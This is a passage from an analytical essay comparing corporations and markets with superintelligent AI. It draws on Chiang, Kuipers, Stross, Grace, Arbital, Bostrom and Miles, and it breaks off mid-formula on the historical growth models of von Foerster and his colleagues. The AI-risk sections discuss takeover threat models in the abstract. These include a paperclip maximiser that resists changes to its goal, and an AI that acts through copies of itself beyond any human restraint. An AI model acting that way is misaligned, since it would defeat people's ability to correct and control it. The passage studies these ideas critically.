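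The critic Benjamin Noys, who coined the word "accelerationism" in 2010, objects to the whole tendency. According to *Accelerationism Without Accelerationism* in The Disorder of Things, he complains that accelerationists celebrate agitation as revolutionary in itself and have no vision of a future beyond disruption. This is a fair criticism of Land, but it applies less well to Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek, whose 2013 manifesto proposed taking over the technology and quantitative methods of modern capitalism for socialist ends.

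Canavan finds a detailed example of their hope in Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *2312*. People in the novel decide through political struggle what the economy should provide, and quantum computers then calculate a year's production for the entire solar system in under a second. Hayek would have objected that faster computers don't help, because the knowledge the planners need never reaches them. Pasquinelli thinks this objection is partly out of date, since companies such as Uber and Airbnb now calculate prices centrally, in real time, from global databases. But Uber learns what a ride is worth by watching drivers and passengers accept or refuse its offers, and it operates in an economy where other people's decisions set the prices of cars, fuel and housing. Its success suggests that one organisation can run a large market, but not that it could replace all markets.

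### Chiang and Davis on who tells the story

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) argues in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* that technologists who fear superintelligent AI are imagining unrestrained capitalism, because that is what they know. He discusses Elon Musk's example of an AI that is given the task of picking strawberries and ends up covering the planet in strawberry fields. Chiang argues that superintelligence is such a vague idea that one could equally well imagine a benevolent genie or a mathematician absorbed in proofs. Salon quotes him as saying that technologists have created "a devil in their own image". He thinks the imaginary AI and companies both lack insight, the ability to step back and ask whether a course of action is a good idea. He wants companies to acquire it and to practise capitalism differently without abandoning it.

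Where a belief comes from doesn't settle whether it is true. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) compares Chiang to someone who lists the ways fusion power plants would resemble stars and concludes that nobody will ever build one. The charge that technologists project capitalism onto AI can also be reversed, since a writer steeped in science fiction may just as easily see AI in capitalism.

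Readers raised a further problem with Chiang's remedy in *Corporations are robots, my friend*, a MetaFilter discussion (2017). One pointed out that an AI that wants only strawberries would reflect on a planet of strawberry fields and approve of it. Another argued that markets select among firms much as training selects among programs, so ethical companies will not spread unless laws or social pressure change what succeeds. In the cloth mill example, an owner who has a moral awakening and refuses to cut costs loses customers to competitors who cut theirs. Regulation that applies to every mill could still work, and Chiang himself complains that people find friendly AI more fun to think about than regulating industry.

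In *Whose Singularity?*, Davis (2021) objects to treating technology as an autonomous force that evolves beyond human control. He argues that people build technology for economic, political and personal purposes, and that talk of an inevitable singularity hides those purposes. He interprets the singularity Kurzweil predicts, a merger of human minds with computers, as a wish among billionaires to make themselves and their wealth immortal. The result, he argues, is corporate sovereignty, in which the business corporation becomes the highest authority over social life and answers to no government.

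Some of Davis's evidence is slight. He cites Google's barges as possible sites for corporate nations beyond the reach of any state, but Google described them as a place to show people new technology and gave the project up in 2014. His more useful point is a general warning that anyone who believes capital is unstoppable has a reason not to regulate it, which suits the people who own most of it. This applies to Land at least as well as to Kurzweil. If Davis is right that identifiable executives are in control, then the problem is that control has passed to the wrong people rather than that nobody has it.

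But people can take every step in a process without controlling its outcome. In a bank run, each depositor has a sensible reason to withdraw money, and together they destroy a bank that none of them wanted to lose. Marx's competing owners are in a similar position. Davis also falls into the habit he criticises when he writes of a "corporate desire for immortality", as though the legal form itself wanted something.

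### Can capital want anything?

Pasquinelli thinks this way of speaking is a modern form of animism, the belief that objects have minds. He is writing about computers, and he suspects that people imagine a hostile mind to avoid political questions. The same could be true of writers who attribute plans to capital. The literary theorist N. Katherine Hayles, whom Canavan cites, takes a more careful position. She argues that a market can sense, process and communicate information, and act on it, without being aware of anything. That would make a market cognitive in a limited way, but it wouldn't by itself give it a goal.

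A common test of whether something has a goal is whether it finds another way to the same result when the first is blocked. Investors pass easily, since they look for another profitable product if a government bans one. Capitalism as a whole does much worse. An agent that wanted the world's capital to grow would prevent depressions, which destroy a great deal of it, and would probably limit pollution that threatens later profits. Capitalism does neither reliably, because each firm acts only for itself. The growth of capital looks like a by-product of many separate, mostly modest aims.

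Capital could be a runaway process without having motives, just as fuel and wind can spread a fire through a city without anything wanting it to spread. The argument requires only that competition keeps firms investing, that the results harm people or escape their control, and that people cannot agree on changes that would bind everyone.

Some versions of this view require capital to have a mind, or at least a model of the world and a plan. In the Quiet Babylon essay, for example, the profit-maximiser realises that it could reshape the planet. Without a mind or a plan of this kind, capital cannot hide its intentions or wait for a good moment to act. Particular firms and owners can do both, and they often organise against laws that would cost them money. Whether people have lost control then depends on how often those firms and owners defeat such laws.

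## The view that corporations are already superhuman agents

Single firms are often good at finding another way when the first is blocked, although capitalism as a whole does this badly. When the United States banned cigarette advertising on television and radio in 1971, the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds began sponsoring stock-car racing, and its brand name still appeared on television. Some writers conclude that a large corporation is already an artificial mind with powers that no human has. This is the single-firm sense of corporate singularity, and it could be true even if the market as a whole has no goals.

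### Kuipers's argument

The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers gives the most careful version of this view in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012). He starts from the definition in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's leading AI textbook, which counts as an agent anything that takes in information about its surroundings through sensors and affects them through actuators, the parts that do the acting. A robot perceives with cameras and acts with motors. A corporation perceives through sales figures, market research and the eyes and ears of its staff, and it acts by hiring people, signing contracts, making goods and suing.

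An intelligent agent also needs knowledge and a way to reason from it. Some of a company's knowledge is in databases and reports, but Kuipers thinks most is in the minds and skills of employees, including their sense of how things are done there. Some of the reasoning follows set procedures, and the rest begins with one person's proposal, which colleagues check against the company's goals before anyone acts on it.

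The textbook definition is broad enough to include a thermostat, which senses and acts. Much therefore depends on whether a company is an agent distinct from the people in it. Kuipers grants that a tiny company is not, but offers Apple as a large one that is. Apple pushed out its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, and Kuipers argues that it could not have fired him if they had been the same agent. In slides on the same argument, he adds that Apple took Jobs back in 1997 and carried on after he died in 2011.

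This shows that Apple was not Jobs, but perhaps it was only the managers and directors who outvoted him. A better reason to treat a company as a separate agent is that a group can reach a conclusion that most of its members reject. Suppose a board's policy is to build a factory if and only if demand will grow and loans will stay cheap.

| | Will demand grow? | Will loans stay cheap? | Build? |
|---|---|---|---|
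| Director A | yes | yes | yes |
| Director B | yes | no | no |
| Director C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If the board votes on the two questions and then applies its policy, the company builds a factory that two of its three directors think is a mistake. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. It means that a company has judgements of its own in a real but modest sense, but it doesn't make those judgements good, let alone superhuman.

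Kuipers treats business corporations as one kind of "corporate entity", a category that also includes charities, unions, churches and governments. He calls these entities ecologically successful because selection has shaped them. Companies that fail to protect their wealth go bankrupt or get bought, so the survivors act as if they had a drive to survive, whether or not anyone gave them one. Unlike people, companies can also split, merge and hide behind dummy companies.

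On this account, corporations' greatest advantage is time. At 5 percent a year, £1,000 grows to about £7,000 in forty years, roughly a working life, and to about £131,000 in a hundred. But few companies get the full benefit. *Dude, you broke the future!* (Stross, 2018) puts the typical lifespan of a company on the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, at 60 years in the 1950s and less than 20 today. Such figures usually measure time on the index, which a company can leave by merging or shrinking, but they still suggest that leading firms don't hold their position for long.

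Kuipers doubts that corporations would exterminate people, since farmers have not exterminated chickens or dairy cows. He sees subjugation as the danger, but thinks people can avoid it.

### A social contract for corporations

Kuipers bases his remedy on the idea of a social contract, in which people give up some freedom in return for security and prosperity. Drivers who agree to keep to the same side of the road, for example, give up a little freedom and travel much more safely. Kuipers wants corporations to accept similar limits. Beyond obeying the law, they would help maintain society and the environment, stop exhausting shared resources, and treat employees, customers and communities fairly.

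Kuipers concludes that the directors of a continuing business may weigh interests other than those of shareholders, provided they can justify doing so by the long-term benefit to shareholders. A company that owns a lot of coastal property could defend spending money on climate change in this way. Many people believe that the law forbids directors to weigh other interests. In *Dodge v. Ford* (1919), a Michigan court held that a business corporation exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders. In 2010 a Delaware court ruled against the directors of Craigslist, who had tried to protect the company's culture at the expense of a shareholder, eBay. But in 1985 Delaware's supreme court had let directors who were resisting a takeover consider employees, customers and the community. A year later it held that once a sale is inevitable, directors must get shareholders the best price.

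Enforcement is harder because social pressure works on people through shame and guilt, and Kuipers thinks corporations are probably not conscious and so feel neither. He suggests corporations could rely on their employees' consciences, as they already rely on their imaginations.

The larger weakness is the appeal to long-term self-interest. A company that pollutes keeps all the money it saves and shares the damage with everyone else, so even a patient company may do best by polluting while others hold back. Kuipers cites Henry Ford, who is said to have paid his workers enough to buy his cars. But Ford employed some 14,000 people when he raised wages in 1914 and sold over 200,000 cars a year, so his workers could only have been a small part of his market. He probably gained more from having fewer workers quit. That benefit went to Ford's company, whereas most of the benefits of a stable climate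 go to others. Kuipers admits in his slides that nobody yet knows how to write the contract.

### Whose goals does a company pursue?

*The UFAI among us*, a LessWrong post, offers a test of whether companies have goals of their own. (UFAI stands for unfriendly AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human good.) Suppose Joe works for Apple and wants Joe to have more money. If Joe could impose this goal on the company, Apple would give its money to Joe. Instead, Apple tries to make money for Apple, which is the same goal with the company in Joe's place.

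Readers of the post replied that "money for Apple" just means money for Apple's shareholders. Others cited executive pay as evidence that some insiders do what Joe cannot. The economist Paul Krugman, whom Futurismic quotes, saw the financial crisis similarly. He thought greedy individuals at firms such as Lehman and AIG had used the corporate form to enrich themselves, often ruining the company. A company that cannot stop its managers from looting it until it collapses is a weak agent.

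Stross can answer this because he never claims that companies have only one goal. He calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs" and dates their invention to between 1553 and 1844, when Britain began letting people register a company for a fee. He compares them to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI like Musk's strawberry picker, except that it turns everything within reach into paperclips. A company's official goal might be to make cars, brew beer or sell insurance. But every company also needs revenue, which Stross compares to a mammal's need to breathe. Revenue is an instrumental goal, worth pursuing because it helps with almost any other goal. Companies also try to expand, and they serve the wishes of whoever is in charge.

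This describes real firms better than the single-minded profit-seeker of popular versions, and it allows for Krugman's executives. It also weakens the comparison with a paperclip maximiser, because an agent with several competing goals, one of which changes with each new chief executive, is less likely to pursue any of them to a disastrous extreme.

The need for revenue becomes dangerous when changing the law is more profitable than pleasing customers. Stross's example is the car. Mass motoring needed fuel stations, roads, jaywalking laws and suburbs, all of which benefited car makers, oil companies, road builders and insurers. Ernest Marples, the British transport minister behind the railway cuts of the 1960s, held shares in a motorway construction firm. Stross counts about 1.25 million road deaths a year worldwide as a side effect of the system. But people can restrain these industries,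 and regulators have made cars far safer since the 1930s, when brakes on all four wheels were optional, and the 1950s, when seat belts were not standard.

Regulation works partly because corporations are slow. They act through meetings, contracts and construction, which gives legislators some time to respond. Stross thinks regulation fails in two main ways. In regulatory capture, officials who come from an industry go easy on it. In regulatory lag, the rules arrive too late. Uber, for example, had existed for eight years when Europe's highest court ruled that it was a taxi service. Stross also claims that corporations have captured democratic institutions, and in an earlier essay he wrote that we live "in the aftermath of an alien invasion". His examples of capture and lag are persuasive, but they support the weaker claim that regulation is patchy and often late.

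Stross rejects the technological singularity as a religious story in disguise. In 2017 he also saw little sign that self-directed AI was coming. That judgement now looks wrong, but his account of corporations doesn't depend on it. According to Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, his main lesson is that corporations are the best model we have for thinking about future nonhuman minds.

### Can organisations make themselves more intelligent?

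One argument is that large organisations can already keep raising their own intelligence, which would matter much more than being merely clever. On this view, a firm's people and computers form one system, so the size of the human brain doesn't limit how much thinking the firm can do. A pharmacy chain that records purchases on loyalty cards and uses the records to set prices and stock shelves handles more information than any manager could. Firms like this invest in their own cognitive powers by hiring analysts, buying computing power and funding AI research. Sometimes each improvement makes the next a little easier, as when programmers use bug-tracking software to track bugs in that same software.

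If this is a version of Good's intelligence explosion, it is happening in thousands of organisations at once. A new AI that began to improve itself would face rivals that were improving too, so no single machine would leap ahead. An article on The Living Library makes the related prediction that the next jump in intelligence will be social and plural because earlier ones were.

Evidence on growing firms counts against this argument. The physicists Luis Bettencourt and Geoffrey West studied more than 23,000 publicly traded companies and found that profit per employee shrinks as the number of employees grows. Bureaucracy seems to cancel the gains from size. Expansion should get easier during an intelligence explosion, but for most firms it gets harder. This is a problem for the argument even if profit is a poor measure of intelligence, and even if a firm may sensibly accept a lower profit per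 employee to earn more in total.

People are a firm's main bottleneck. A firm can copy a program in seconds, but a second engineer needs about as long as the first to learn how a complicated system works. A firm also can't rewrite its employees to care only about its success, and bonuses and share options are weak substitutes.

As with Land's feedback loop, self-improvement runs away only if the gains don't shrink from one round to the next. If each round yields 110 percent of the gain from the round before, the fiftieth round after the first yields about 117 times as much as the first. Firms do improve themselves, but that doesn't tell us whether their gains grow or shrink. Their history suggests that the gains shrink, because many firms have had strong reasons to multiply their power and none has done so without limit.

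Corporations do get better over long periods. A reader of *The UFAI among us* guessed that a present-day company sent back to the 1950s, using only the technology of that time, would quickly outcompete its rivals through better methods, and that the same would hold for any fifty-year gap back to the Middle Ages. This is plausible, but fifty years is long enough for competitors to copy each other's methods, which is largely why no firm has got far ahead of the rest. The prediction that an explosion would be spread widely depends on this copying. If one organisation made an advance that its rivals could not discover or copy in time, it could pull ahead of them all. That seems more likely as computers take over more of a firm's thinking, because the limits of its human members then matter less.

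### Opposite lessons from the same comparison

In his 2017 essay on Common Dreams, Jeremy Lent concludes that people who fear a future AI have overlooked the one they already live with, the corporation. He blames a design flaw in limited liability. Suppose a voyage is equally likely to make £500 or lose £500, and an investor puts in £100. The voyage breaks even on average, but the investor can gain £500 and lose only £100, for an average gain of £200, while creditors bear the rest of any loss. The investor therefore has a reason to back reckless voyages, which the designers of the rule never intended. Lent oversimplifies the history, since ordinary British companies got limited liability only after 1844, but the incentive is real, and it resembles the way a badly specified goal can mislead an AI.

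Lent's claim that corporations have "literally taken over the world" is much weaker. His main statistic is that 69 of the world's hundred largest economies are corporations. It seems to come from comparing company revenue with government revenue rather than with the size of national economies. Revenue also exaggerates a company's size relative to a country's. A shop that buys a television for £400 and sells it for £500 has £500 of revenue but adds only £100 to national output. Lent's remedies include worker-owned cooperatives, such as Spain's Mondragon, and a requirement that every corporate charter set social and environmental goals as well as financial ones. In proposing these, he assumes that governments can still overrule corporations when they choose to.

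Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, also compares AI to corporations, to make AI seem less alien. In a November 2025 talk, which the Harvard Gazette reported in *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he said that corporations, democracies, religions and cultures are already superintelligent because they have capabilities that individuals lack. One of his examples is kaizen, the Japanese practice of giving factory workers carefully chosen information about the whole production process so that they can improve their own part of it. *Why Glen Weyl Says Superintelligence Is Already Here—and It's Social* (December 2025), from Columbia's Data Science Institute, reports the same view. Weyl wants engineers to build AI into human institutions and thinks that systems cut off from people become dangerous because they lose the feedback that keeps them stable.

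Weyl's advice may be good, but his definition is easy to meet. Two people can carry a piano that neither could lift alone, and nobody would call them superhuman. A group can have abilities its members lack without coming close to superintelligence in the usual sense, which requires far surpassing the best humans at nearly every cognitive task.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), the AI researcher Katja Grace tests the standard argument that AI could end humanity by applying it to corporations. According to that argument, superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be bad by human standards, and systems with such abilities and goals will probably get their way. Corporations also pursue goals that differ from human welfare, and they can do things that no individual can. By the same reasoning, we should expect corporations either to destroy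 humanity quickly or to gradually take control of the future. Since people don't generally regard corporations as a threat to human survival, Grace thinks the argument must be missing something.

Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum answered Grace by pointing to differences between corporations and AI. A corporation consists of people, who can refuse to take part in anything too objectionable, and large conspiracies tend to leak. An AI working with copies of itself would have neither problem. Even a perfectly united Walmart would also be heavily outnumbered, since its roughly 2.1 million employees are less than a tenth of one percent of the world's workers. Grace anticipated such replies, and argues that if these differences explain why corporations are survivable, people who argue for AI risk should state them and show that they apply. That is a reasonable demand, and it moves the dispute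 from intelligence in general to more specific matters, such as whether AI systems will depend on human cooperation.

Lent would reject her premise instead. He thinks the gradual takeover is well under way, so for him the record of corporations confirms the argument about AI.

Both of them may be looking at the wrong organisations. The governments of the United States and China are far more powerful than any company, and it is natural to compare the most powerful AI with the most powerful organisations. The record of governments is much less comforting than that of companies. Governments have built enough nuclear weapons to kill much of humanity and have come close to using them more than once. Some have seized enormous power over their own citizens and caused disasters that killed millions. But no government has ever ruled everyone or lasted forever.

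Governments may also be the reason that companies look fairly harmless. It is easy to imagine a company wanting nuclear weapons, but no state would let it keep them. Companies did more harm when governments were more permissive. The English East India Company had an army of more than 200,000 men in the early nineteenth century and conquered much of India, until the British government took over its territories in 1858. If governments are the reason companies look harmless, Grace's reassurance is weaker, because there may be nothing comparable to restrain the most capable AI systems. The example also weakens the claim that corporations are beyond control, since even a company with its own army eventually lost to a state. Kuipers counts governments among his artificial creatures, so on his terms one species has been restraining another, and people's freedom depends heavily on how much say they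 have in government, the stronger of the two.

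## The view that the comparison with superintelligence fails

Grace wrote that corporations cause problems which people can keep under control, "for some definition of 'under control'", and challenged those who fear AI to say how AI differs from them. *Corporations vs. superintelligences* gives a detailed answer. This article from Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend), considers how far companies have each of the abilities that would make an AI dangerous. It concludes that for most of these abilities, companies are about as capable as the people who work there.

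### Work that divides and work that doesn't

Companies do best at work that many people can do at the same time. At Boeing, one team can design a wing while others design the cabin and the wiring, and the resulting airliner is probably far better than any a single Boeing engineer could design. Arbital accepts that companies are strongly superhuman at this kind of work.

Other work can't be divided among many people. Arbital gives the example of a company the size of Microsoft trying to win at the board game Go in 2010, when the best human players were still stronger than any computer. The company could pick its strongest player, but a thousand weaker colleagues would be little help, and it would probably lose to the world champion. If it hired the champion, it would play exactly as well as the champion does.

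A 1999 chess game provides some evidence. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat "the World", tens of thousands of people who voted online on each move. The World played far better than its average voter could have, largely because many voters followed the analysis of a few strong players. So the crowd got close to the level of its best members, but its size wasn't enough to beat Kasparov.

AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* surveys experiments on small groups, which usually did better than individuals. In a 1932 study, groups of four solved reasoning problems much more often than people working alone, partly because members caught each other's mistakes. In a 1938 study, groups were better at solving crosswords but not at making them. In a 1952 study of puzzles like twenty questions, pairs beat individuals, but groups of four did no better than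 pairs. These experiments mostly compared groups with people of similar average ability, so they don't show that a group can outdo its best member. The groups were also far smaller than a company of 100,000 people, so the results may not apply to one.

Arbital suspects that business strategy is more like Go than like airliner design, and that companies are often worse strategists than their cleverest employee. One sign of this, from a reader's comment on the AI Impacts article, is that a company's share price often jumps when it fires its chief executive or abandons something that many investors had long considered a mistake. The reader concluded that companies are not superintelligent, because outsiders can see better ways for them to reach their own goals, whereas an ordinary player can't improve on a modern chess program's moves. Another reader replied that whether someone can improve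 on a company's choices always depends on who is trying. A company that investors can outguess may still outplan most of its customers.

### Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three ways a mind could surpass ours. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, a speed superintelligence does what a person does much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and is especially good at tasks that can be split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do at all, just as people can do work that other animals can't.

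According to AISafety.info, companies come closest to collective superintelligence. A company can design every part of a smartphone at once, or sell coffee in thousands of places. But no company, however large, could write an operating system in a minute, so companies don't have superhuman speed. AISafety.info argues that they don't have superhuman quality of thought either, because ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to come up with Einstein's theory of general relativity.

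The Einstein example is less clear-cut than it looks, because a friend from his student days had to introduce him to the geometry that his theory needed, which several mathematicians had developed over decades. A comment on AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* goes further and suggests that many ordinary minds, if cleverly organised, could emulate a greater one. That may be possible in principle, since a brain consists of cells that understand nothing, but nobody has yet found a way to organise average physicists to do what Einstein did. People exchange ideas at a few words a second, and much of what an expert knows never reaches anyone else.

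Strictly, companies don't qualify even as collective superintelligences. *Collective superintelligence*, an online encyclopedia entry, gives Bostrom's definition, which requires performance that vastly outstrips "that of any current cognitive system". Existing companies are themselves current cognitive systems, so none can meet it. The standard also changes over time, and Bostrom suggests that humanity today approaches superintelligence by the standards of the Ice Age. The type of advantage a company has is therefore more informative than whether it counts as a superintelligence.

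Bostrom adds that a society with more collective intelligence need not be wiser or better off, and critics of the market have long made a similar complaint. He also thinks each kind of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. A company without superhuman speed might still build a machine that has it.

### The best of many ideas

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, used a simple model to estimate how much adding people can improve a team's thinking. In the model, each person proposes one idea and the team keeps the best. The quality of ideas is normally distributed around an average of 100, with a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds of ideas score between 80 and 120.

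The best of n ideas falls below some level y only if all n of them do. If F(y) is the chance that one person's idea falls below y, and people think independently, then

P(best idea is below y) = F(y)ⁿ

One person's idea scores above 140 about 2 percent of the time. A team of a hundred people has about a 90 percent chance of producing at least one idea above 140, because the chance that all their ideas fall short is about 10 percent.

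Miles estimated the average best idea by simulation, but the figures he gives in the video are lower than his stated assumptions imply. They would fit a standard deviation of about 10 to 12, not the 20 he assumed. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* (Gwern) gives exact values of 0.564 standard deviations above the mean for two people and 2.508 for a hundred. *Distribution of the maximum of random variables* (Grossmann 2022) gives 3.241 for a thousand. Multiplying these values by 20 and adding 100 gives the corrected scores.

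| People on the team | Expected best idea | Miles's figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 | 107 |
| 100 | 150 | about 125 |
| 1,000 | 165 | about 135 |
| 8 billion | about 228 | none |

The corrected figures are more favorable to teams, but they still support Miles's conclusion that the returns diminish quickly. Going from one person to a hundred adds 50 points, while the next nine hundred people add only 15. A team would need more than two million people to double the hundred-person team's lead over the average individual from 50 points to 100.

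In this model, the best idea from a thousand people scores between about 154 and 181 in 95 percent of cases. One person working alone would score 154 or higher less than once in two hundred attempts. Miles grants that such a team is superintelligent in a sense. But each of its ideas comes from one person, so it can't have an idea that no person could have.

The model also overstates how well a group can do, because it assumes that people think independently. Colleagues have often read the same books, attended the same meetings and acquired the same blind spots. If the quality of any two colleagues' ideas has a correlation of 0.5, the expected quality of the best idea from a hundred people falls from 150 to about 135.

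But companies also combine ideas rather than only picking from finished ones, and a mediocre proposal may contain the part that a better one lacked. Miles treats specialisation separately, using the example of a rocket company whose experts on engines, aerodynamics and electronics together know more than any one engineer could. He thinks this makes a company's intelligence broader than a person's but no higher in any one field. His view seems too strict for the design of an airliner, whose quality depends on how well the parts work together, but it is plausible for a strategy that has to make sense as a whole.

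### Recognising the best idea

A team gains nothing from its best idea unless somebody recognises it. Suppose managers rate a hundred ideas, and their ratings correlate at 0.5 with the ideas' real quality. The idea they choose will average about 125, which is only half the possible gain. If their ratings are unrelated to quality, it will average 100, the same as an idea from one person.

Recognising a good idea is often easier than having one, but not always. Anyone can see that a rocket has failed once it explodes, but predicting the explosion from the blueprints takes nearly the same skills as designing a rocket that won't explode. Companies can avoid this problem by building and testing things, but that is slow and expensive, and some decisions, such as a merger, allow only one attempt.

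Miles gives an example of an idea that people would have rejected. When the program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, a commentator took the program's move 37 for a mistake, but it turned out to be crucial to AlphaGo's win. A committee of human experts would probably have turned the move down if a junior employee had suggested it.

One reader of *Superintelligence 5* thinks science has the same problem. The reader estimates that significant advances per scientist fell at least a thousandfold between 1800 and 2000, and argues that researchers can't notice most of what their colleagues produce. Another reader, a physicist who had worked on graphene, replied that scientists do the easy experiments first and each later one is harder. Both explanations would fit such a decline, so the estimate can't show how much science loses by overlooking good work.

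### Throughput and delay

Hiring more people increases a company's throughput, the amount of work it completes in a given time. It does much less to reduce delay, the time one piece of work takes from start to finish. Miles compares a company to a disk full of data sent by post, which carries far more than an old dial-up connection could but takes days to arrive.

The difference depends on how much of the work has to happen in sequence. Take a project that would occupy one person for 120 months, and suppose that 6 of those months consist of steps that each depend on the one before. If the other 114 months of work divide perfectly, n people finish in

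6 + 114/n months

Ten people need about 17 months, a hundred need about 7, and ten thousand still need slightly more than 6. Real teams take longer because they also have to explain things to each other. But a hundred people who thought ten times as fast would finish in about three weeks, because speed shortens the sequential steps too. This is why Arbital treats speed as a real difference between companies and AI, which could think much faster than people as well as work in large numbers.

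Companies can seem quick when they have prepared. *Superintelligence 5* uses the example of someone stealing chewing gum from Target, the American retail chain. An employee can react at once, but the company took months or years to work out the procedures and incentives that put the employee there. When something happens that nobody planned for, the company has to hold meetings. Miles too thinks this slowness helps governments control companies.

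### Changing how a company thinks

Arbital argues that while a company can't rewrite its employees' minds, a paperclip maximiser might improve its own algorithms directly. The maximiser could also run more copies of itself that cooperate perfectly, or grow into one much larger mind whose parts don't have to communicate by talking.

Arbital argues that most companies show little interest even in improvements they could make. Its main example is the internal prediction market, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will be ready on time. The price of a bet gives an estimate of how likely that outcome is. Very few companies use these markets, and Arbital suggests that managers may dislike having their overconfident forecasts exposed. This is a guess, and there are more innocent explanations, such as too few employees bothering to bet. Either way, managers who wanted only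 to maximise profit would presumably try harder to find out when they were wrong.

### Rivals and private interests

Even a brilliant company would have to deal with other companies, governments, trading partners and the public, all made up of people who think as fast as its own staff. An AI might not face such evenly matched opposition. Arbital gives the example of two AI projects that are two months apart. If the leading system thought a thousand times as fast as a person, those two months would equal more than 160 years of human thought. Whether the lead became decisive would depend on how much there was still to gain from further research.

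Arbital also points out that a company's interests differ from those of the people who act for it. If a company stood to profit from the murder of a rival's chief executive, most of the profit would go to shareholders, while the employees who arranged the murder would risk prison. Laws and public opinion can restrain a company by threatening its managers personally, even when the company could easily afford the fine. An AI that acted through copies of itself would have no managers to threaten.

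This restraint works best against crimes that are obvious and easy to trace to someone, and less well when the harm is slow, legal or spread over thousands of small decisions. Arbital concedes that tobacco companies have behaved psychopathically towards the outside world. Their employees would have refused to help exterminate humanity, but many were willing to sell cigarettes.

Arbital objects to two conclusions drawn from the comparison. One is that superintelligent AI would be no more dangerous than corporations, which doesn't follow if the differences between them matter. The other is that corporations are "the real danger". Arbital calls this derailing unless the speaker has first shown that superintelligence is harmless or very unlikely. That seems unfair, because people can warn about one danger without first proving that another is harmless.

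### What the law requires of directors

It is at best half true that the law obliges every public company to maximise returns to its shareholders, though people who compare companies to a paperclip maximiser often say so. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby Stores, Inc* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that corporate law does not require companies to pursue profit "at the expense of everything else". However, the case was about religious freedom, and American company law comes mainly from the states. Delaware matters most, since 344 of the Fortune 500 companies were incorporated there in 2024, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Texas, Delaware, and the New Controller Primacy* (2025).

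In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), the Delaware judge J. Travis Laster distinguishes two standards for directors. The standard of conduct describes what directors ought to do, which in Delaware is to promote the value of the company for the benefit of its stockholders, and the claim is correct to that extent. The standard of review is the test a court applies when somebody sues, and it is usually much more lenient. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors acted in good faith and on an informed basis. Directors who raise wages because they think it will help the company in the long run don't have to prove that no other policy would have earned more.

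Texas put a version of this rule into statute in 2025. As the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) explains, a claimant there must rebut the presumption and prove a breach of duty that involved fraud or other serious misconduct. Courts are stricter when directors have a serious conflict of interest.

Founders can probably change the standard of conduct as well. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Delaware Chancery Weighs In on Maximizing Shareholder Value* (2024) describes Laster's example of a company whose charter limits it to running a river ferry. Its directors may not replace the ferry with a toll bridge, even if the bridge would make more money. Laster's remarks on this point are not binding, and the legal scholar Stephen Bainbridge doubts that companies can opt out of maximising shareholder wealth. British law leaves more to directors' judgement. According to the official notes to the *Companies Act 2006*,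 directors must do what they believe in good faith is most likely to make the company succeed for its members, while taking into account matters such as employees and the community.

Courts enforce a company's default purpose loosely, and founders and legislators can rewrite it, whereas a paperclip maximiser has one fixed goal and would resist attempts to change it.

### The reply from the market sense

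These arguments count heavily against the idea that a single firm is a superhuman mind. But someone who thinks the market as a whole is a runaway process can accept nearly all of them, because several of the limits on one firm disappear when many firms compete.

In 1975 an engineer at Kodak built the first digital camera. Kodak made its money from film and was slow to pursue the invention. Other companies pursued it, which Kodak's managers could not prevent, and Kodak filed for bankruptcy in 2012. In a market, a new product needs only one firm willing to back it and enough customers willing to buy it, so no single committee has to recognise its value.

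Competition restrains any one firm, but in Marx's account it also forces every firm to keep investing, whatever its managers prefer.

*McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* shows how the law adds to this pressure. A shareholder in Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, argued that most investors own shares in many companies and so depend on the whole economy, and that Meta's directors should therefore avoid profits that did more damage elsewhere. The complaint cited reports that Meta's own research had found Instagram worsened body image problems for one in three teenage girls. Laster, the judge, dismissed the case because directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that one company. He compared the shareholder's complaint to the problem of a factory that saves money by polluting, which legislators can address through regulation or taxes. Even if they don't, no board has a duty to look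 after the economy as a whole.

A market isn't a superintelligence, even though, as a reader of the AI Impacts article observed, it draws on the knowledge of far more people than any firm employs. Share prices are very hard to beat as forecasts, but nobody knows how to get a stock market to design a nuclear reactor. Engineers can learn from a price that electricity is valuable, but they still have to work out how to generate it.

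People who use "singularity" in the market sense therefore have to give up the most frightening part of the comparison, an adversary that plans ahead and outwits everyone. They also claim that growth feeds on itself and that people can no longer stop it. Those claims don't depend on intelligence, so Arbital's list of mental abilities doesn't show whether they are true.

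## Whether the world economy has been heading for a singularity

Historical records of population and output offer a way to test whether growth feeds on itself. If it does, the percentage growth rate should rise as population and output increase, which means that B is above zero in the growth equation. The best-known attempt to fit a growth curve with B above zero to these records predicted a singularity on a date that has now passed.

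### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population, which ran from the time of Christ to the 1950s. The three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois and had an unusual view of how populations grow. Biologists generally assumed that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, multiply until they compete for food and then level off. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought people might be different because they communicate. People can form coalitions, and a large enough coalition is in effect a single player in a game against nature. A bigger population would then cooperate more effectively, live better and grow faster. As a formula,

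growth rate of N = a·N^(1/k)

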